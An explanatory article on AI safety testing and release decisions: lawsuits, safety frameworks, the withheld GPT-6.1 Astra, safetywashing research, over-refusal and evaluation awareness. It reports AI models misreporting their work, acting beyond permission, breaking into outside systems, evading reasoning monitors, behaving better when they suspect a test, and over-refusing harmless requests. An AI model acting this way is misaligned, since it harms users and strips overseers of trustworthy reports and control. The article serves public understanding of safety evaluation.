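OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the current version is less dangerous. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of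 the new protections did not work as intended. The states, which have yet to prove their claims in court, want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI also said that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In an earlier letter, posted on the Iowa Attorney General's website, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI and twelve other companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that they were seriously concerned about sycophantic chatbots.

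## Why did safety become a condition for releasing a model?

The attorneys general were worried about harm to people who use chatbots now. Many AI researchers worry more about future systems that could escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people. Developers use "safety" and "alignment" for work on both problems, although the people who raised these concerns have often disagreed about which matters more. Since 2023, both concerns have given companies reasons to test a model before releasing it, and occasionally to hold it back.

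### Two meanings of alignment

In the everyday sense, an aligned chatbot does what people want without insulting them, misleading them or helping criminals. Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless" describes this fairly well. The other sense comes from an older argument about machines much more capable than people. In the 2010s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such a machine might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly, and resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal. An assistant that is polite in every conversation could still be misaligned in this sense.

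The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the risk of catastrophe seriously from the start. Many specialists shared their concern. In the spring 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The disagreement over priorities became very public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written the 2021 paper on the dangers of large models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. They wanted regulators to deal with harms companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation, the use of people's data without consent and the concentration of power. In May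 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

People who prioritize catastrophic risks argue that some failures would be irreversible, so developers must take precautions before there is direct evidence of danger. Their critics answer that regulators can already identify the victims of present harms, and that talk of superintelligence makes the products look more powerful and their makers less responsible. The two groups compete for money and lawmakers' attention, but they can support many of the same measures. For example, requiring developers to publish their safety tests is useful for addressing both kinds of harm.

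### Bing Chat

A few weeks before the open letter, a Microsoft chatbot had given both groups an example to cite. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft began letting selected users try the chatbot in its Bing search engine. When one user asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film, it insisted that it was still 2022 and told him he had "not been a good user". When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him, it replied that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. In a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

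Microsoft explained that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation. Although Microsoft had announced that users gave 71% of the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up, some conversations were bad enough to make the news around the world.

The chatbot could only write text, so it could not carry out a threat, and Microsoft fixed the fault in days with a crude limit. But the episode worried people who expected later models to do more than write text, because one of the world's largest companies had released a model without knowing how it would behave in a long conversation. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced when the trouble began.

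### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI announced GPT-4 the same day and published a system card, a report on the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. The company had finished training the base model in August 2022 and said it then spent six months making it safer and more aligned. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to biological weapons, tried to provoke harmful behavior. When someone asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version listed methods, but the released version refused to answer.

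OpenAI's researchers postponed the question of when a model should refuse requests while working on InstructGPT. For GPT-4, they wrote rules about refusals and had a copy of GPT-4 check answers against those rules during reinforcement learning. An answer earned extra reward for refusing a harmful request or for not refusing a harmless one.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, and that it followed company policy on sensitive subjects such as self-harm 29% more often. On a standard set of prompts, 0.73% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI ran these tests itself, against its own policies. The first two figures are also relative, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 still complied with dangerous requests.

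The card also covered catastrophic risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that it could not do so effectively. In one exercise, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. It told a hired worker that it was not a robot but had poor eyesight. The testers could not train the model further and did not have the version OpenAI released, so they may have underestimated what it could do.

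OpenAI did not state in advance what result would have stopped GPT-4's release. It had hired forecasters to study whether the model would speed up a race between companies, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk. OpenAI went ahead with the release, five weeks after Microsoft had begun offering the model to the public.

### From promises to laws

Governments asked for promises before they passed laws.

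| Date | Step | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House to test models before release, partly with outside experts | None |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England | None |
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | None |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | European Commission, from August 2026 |
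| January 2026 | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act takes effect | State attorney general |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a new accord at the White House | None |

The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models, often before release, but neither institute can stop a company from releasing one. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, siding with the people who were more worried about catastrophe.

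Shortly before Bletchley, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a practice that went further than testing. A company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and be ready to pause development or release if the safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had published such a framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4, lists conditions for halting development among the features these documents share.

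Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about critical incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

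OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both the EU and California. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Flattery and bad advice rarely cause harm on that scale, and the states that sued OpenAI over them in October used consumer protection law instead.

California requires a company to follow the rules it has written for itself, rather than setting a score that a model must reach. Breaking those rules can now be a breach of the law, which gives companies a reason to word them loosely.

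### From a test result to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

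The newer governance framework explains how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores are significant. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability. Experts investigate further after a high score, because it does not prove that the model has the ability. OpenAI has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed when they could not rule the ability out.

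OpenAI followed this procedure in August and September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Another reason for caution was that in July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face's computers during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

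OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains why OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it produced a file that took over a computer when someone opened it in a well-protected browser.

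The company then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past Astra, but OpenAI also had separate filters, which it had already strengthened for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without the safeguards it has in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 48% in a test it describes in similar terms, but also reports zero for Astra.

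OpenAI released the model in early September and at first let only a small group use its most advanced hacking abilities. A Critical result therefore led to several weeks' delay, more safeguards and restricted access, but not to a ban. The rules require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and people at OpenAI decide what is sufficient. The launch announcement called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI had begun to advertise alignment alongside intelligence, although the announcement also listed many benchmark scores.

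### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model wrote better than earlier ones and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

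Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Its persistence may also have contributed to that behaviour. A model that never gives up will complete more tasks, including some it should have abandoned, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have looked like an improvement on a test that counts only completed tasks.

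OpenAI made this decision because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of its behavior. A capability threshold doesn't explain it, because the company had just released a model at the Critical level. A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. In 2026 it had tests for deception and for staying within a task, and it acted on the results.

OpenAI's circumstances also made the decision easier. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and expected its next models to be more capable still. It was under pressure after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at the White House the next day. These circumstances may have influenced the announcement, but if OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it could have delayed the model without telling a newspaper that the model deceived people.

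OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks later, and released GPT-6.2 Astra. The main safety findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, were mixed. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model:

- scored about the same on most alignment tests
- was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work
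- showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test
- was better, in some tests, at evading software that monitors its written reasoning

Omitting a known obstacle is close to the dishonesty for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, though the fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark, to judge whether the new model met OpenAI's standard or the company accepted a similar fault. Mowshowitz thinks that merely matching the old scores means losing ground, since more capable models face harder situations and the tests become more misleading.

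Microsoft has proposed a different way to deal with models that are too persistent. Its draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If Microsoft trained its models this way, some would probably score lower on tests of completed work, and Microsoft would have to accept that. At the time of the report, the company had not yet used the draft in training. It planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

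### Pressure to lower the bar

Companies can change the conditions they set for themselves. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. By then, critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its standards to release models faster and of publishing safety reports late.

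The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI brought the subject back, as manipulation, in the May 2026 document because the EU's code of practice lists it as a risk that companies must assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined tiers for it, though it has for weapons and hacking.

Anthropic has loosened its rules too. In February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, *Time* reported. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world might become less safe. This argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company accepts it, the least careful one determines how fast they all move.

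Safety requirements can also become stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. A check before release does little to stop agents from breaking into other computers during development, as OpenAI's did in July.

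Companies still judge most of the evidence themselves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision under its framework. They also bear the cost of a delay. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more time for safety measures to catch up, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

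On 29 September, the day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the accord at the White House. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

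## Do safety scores measure anything apart from capability?

Auditors who assess these companies' controls will need to know what a good safety score means. If a score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, it measures capability, and a developer who has only trained a larger model can report the higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, set out to measure how many popular safety tests allow it.

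The researchers did not think argument could settle whether safety scores measure anything apart from capability. Truthfulness, for example, seems different from knowledge, because a model could have learned the right answer and still give a false one. But most truthfulness tests mark answers right or wrong, just as knowledge tests do. Both points are plausible, so the researchers examined the scores.

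### A single number for capability

They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and tests of mathematics. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. A standard technique called principal component analysis then gave each benchmark a weight:

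capability score of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

B_i1 is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, B_i2 its score on the second, and so on. The technique finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, the result is close to an average of all 12.

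This score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, its older and smaller Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low.

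| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
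| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study correlated closely with capability. Their correlations with training computation were mostly similar, so a developer could expect a better score on these tests just from using more computation in training.

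More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, but somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which records what a model does when it can gain power by behaving badly. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking each test.

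Small differences in a test's design also affected its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. In the first, the text leaves the answer open, and a biased model falls back on stereotypes. In the second, the text supplies the answer. Scores on the first kind had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, and scores on the second had a correlation of 0.77. BBQ includes the second kind as a comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind had reported results on it as a measure of safety.

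### How accuracy gets into a safety score

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, shows how this mixing can happen. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, it has two parts:

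Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time and always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, but its score is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05, which is much better (lower) because it makes fewer mistakes.

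Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with MMLU accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but it is misleading for ranking different models.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with capability. They want test designers to remove the influence of capability from the score itself, because instructions for using a test have rarely stopped people from misusing it. They also say developers should claim an improvement in safety only when it exceeds what greater capability alone would bring.

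### How far do these results reach?

A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous together is safer with a model that knows the answer. The high correlations show only that a developer would learn little from a safety test beyond what a general benchmark already showed. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to larger models and work on the ones that larger models will not solve.

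"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", which introduced both tests, acknowledged that it neglected safety. The correlations for these two tests therefore count more against developers who present preference scores as evidence of alignment than against the tests.

WMDP safety scores tend to fall as models become more capable, so Ren and colleagues do not consider the benchmark open to safetywashing. But the correlation of −0.88 is about as strong as QuALITY's 0.89, so on ordinary models WMDP is nearly a capability test with the sign reversed. It becomes informative about safety when a developer tries to remove a model's dangerous knowledge or block access to it, and then checks whether the model has kept its other abilities.

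The sample had only 26 models, and models from the same family are not really independent cases. With so few models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.64, which is roughly the figure for Chatbot Arena. The models also varied widely in size, and almost any test that requires understanding will separate a half-billion-parameter model from one with 70 billion. The correlations could be far weaker among the leading models, which are much closer in capability.

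The models in the study were from 2024 or earlier, and the paper says researchers should repeat the measurements as training methods change. Sycophancy is a good candidate for retesting because it got worse with capability in the study, but GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and, in OpenAI's tests, less sycophantic. One pair of models can't show that the general pattern has changed, but it does suggest that a developer can overcome the pattern by targeting a behaviour in training and testing.

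Resistance to jailbreaks also seems to depend on what the developer does. The time testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection differed between companies, and the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

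### Why refusals need two measurements

A weak model can refuse a request as easily as a strong one, so refusal rates need not depend on capability. But a useless model can score perfectly by refusing everything, a problem DeepMind had to allow for with Sparrow. On a test with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, such a model would refuse every harmful request but also every harmless one.

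| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Usually tells them apart | 95 | 97 | 96 |

A developer who reported only the first column would rank the model that refuses everything as the safest. Averaged over both columns, that model does no better than one with no safeguards.

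Even the third model would annoy many people, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The model refuses 95 of these and 2,997 (3%) of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 97% of its refusals are mistakes. To avoid irritating users, a developer has to make the model refuse a very small share of harmless requests. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests understates this problem.

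Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. The words "kill" and "python" make the request sound violent. The paper warns that training a model to refuse more of the harmful requests can also make it refuse more of the harmless ones that resemble them.

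*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found no sign across 21 models that the safest ones are those that refuse too much. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". The refusal rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests.

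Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The result is also consistent with the warning about stricter training. Making one model more cautious may well increase both kinds of refusal, but some models are much better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. Those differences can hide the trade-off when models are compared. A developer can therefore aim to improve on both measures at once.

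Over-refusal is worse in some newer kinds of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of requests that only seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. All the models refused less when they also received a written description of the background, apparently because they had been missing context. The wording of their standing instructions also changed the rates. Instructions to scrutinise requests made some models refuse more and others refuse less in certain categories.

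All these figures depend on a judgment about which requests are harmless. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge whether each refusal was unwarranted. If GPT-5.1 were too cautious, it would accept some unwarranted refusals, and the models being tested would look better than they are.

Companies face the same choice when they set the filters around their products. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Mythos, which it offers to vetted organisations, and as Claude Fable, which anyone can use and which has stricter safeguards for biology and hacking. Anthropic released version 5.1 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) said that Fable's filters would still block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution".

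In early tests of version 5.2, released in November, the filters blocked about 55% fewer requests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), in the trade publication Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the two measurements are meant to detect this kind of improvement. But the 55% figure covers all blocked requests, so it can't show on its own whether the filters became more precise or more lenient.

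### When a model suspects a test

Many of the tests that looked least like capability tests in 2024 measured models' behavior rather than their knowledge. Developers use these tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but the prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the cases it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share s of the test cases, then:

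measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 10% of the test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 27%, close to the true rate. If it suspects 96% of them, the measured rate is 1.2%, although it would still misbehave 30% of the time in real use. More capable models are better at recognising tests, so a safety score could improve with capability even if real behaviour stayed the same.

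Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier and less capable model. Capability alone therefore can't explain these scores, and the fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

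When AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). A model can consider this without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as it otherwise would. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

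Anthropic also looked for cases in which the suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. An investigator reviewed records of that behaviour with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

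The critique mainly objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that suspects it is being tested might become more careful, or it might take a risk because it thinks nothing real is at stake. A developer could measure the effect by comparing how the same model behaves in otherwise similar scenarios that it does and does not take for tests.

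An incident at AISI shows why this matters. In a hacking exercise, the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

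Both organisations later found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may just have noticed more often that they were in a test. Either would lower the rate of bad behaviour, so the score can't show which explanation is right.

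### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Because no single test is conclusive, developers combine many kinds of evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It first claims that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", and its later claims cover their alignment and the safeguards around them. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

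METR, an independent evaluator, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

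Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no way to check it against the company's other records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but they say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review is more credible because Anthropic allowed an unflattering verdict to appear.

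If models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, the case for their safety weakens as they become more capable. METR (November 2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. It had already raised its rating from "very low" to "low" by September, because incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain about its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the rating for Mythos 5.2, but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He wants the company to say what result would have changed its mind.

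Developers can also monitor a model in use, commonly by having a second model review its actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This does not require a convincing test, but the second model has to recognise what the first is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

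## How is usefulness outside the laboratory measured?

Safety tests and preference votes assess what a model writes, not whether it helps the reader finish a report sooner, learn anything or get better medical care. Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to judge whether it does, and the results often conflict: how many people use chatbots, how satisfied those people are, trials with a comparison group, and expert grading of models' attempts at real work.

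### Who uses chatbots, and for what?

The most detailed study of use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. It found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts this at 700 million weekly users and says the study drew on 1.5 million conversations. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) points out that many of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't get.

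To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model, rather than people, sort a random sample of messages by purpose. The sample left out business accounts, users under 18 and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, though work messages also grew, from about 213 million to 716 million a day. The study understates the work share because many companies buy separate business accounts for their staff.

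Writing made up 40% of work messages in June 2025, according to figures from the study quoted in National Review. About two thirds of all writing requests were for changes to the user's own text, such as editing or translation. Requests for teaching or tutoring made up 10% of all messages. Only 4.2% concerned programming, although AI developers test and advertise their models' programming skills more than almost any other. Professional programmers often use AI through other software, which the study did not cover.

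OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In the same month, 44% of American adults, and 61% of those under 30, told Pew Research Center that they used ChatGPT at least sometimes. Google's Gemini came second with 24% of adults. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, though its app still gained users if the whole market grew by more than 53% over that year.

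Heavy use is good evidence that people expect to get something from a chatbot, since most of them are free to stop, but it is much weaker evidence that they get it. A user who needs four attempts to get a usable paragraph sends four times as many messages as one who gets it on the first. Someone may also use a chatbot out of habit, for company or because an employer insists on it, and a student who has it write every essay may use it daily and learn less. Larger datasets do not remove this problem. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI launched a tool for exploring ChatGPT use, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but metadata can't be used to tell whether an answer was right.

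Chatterji and colleagues tried to measure benefit more directly by using a model to classify, from each user's next message, whether the user seemed satisfied. By July 2025, the model was rating more than four times as many exchanges good as bad, but users who believe a wrong answer will also seem satisfied.

Economists have also measured usefulness by estimating how much people would have to be paid to give a product up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that the average American user would want $98 to go without generative AI for a month, which implies a benefit of about $97 billion a year. This method captures value that doesn't appear in company revenue, since most users pay nothing, but it still depends on users' own opinion of how much the technology helps them.

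### Are users satisfied?

Satisfaction surveys rely on what people report about their experience. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed 388 active users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit. They compared products using only the answers of the 237 people who took the second version of the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude averaged 3.80, and ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek both averaged 3.78.

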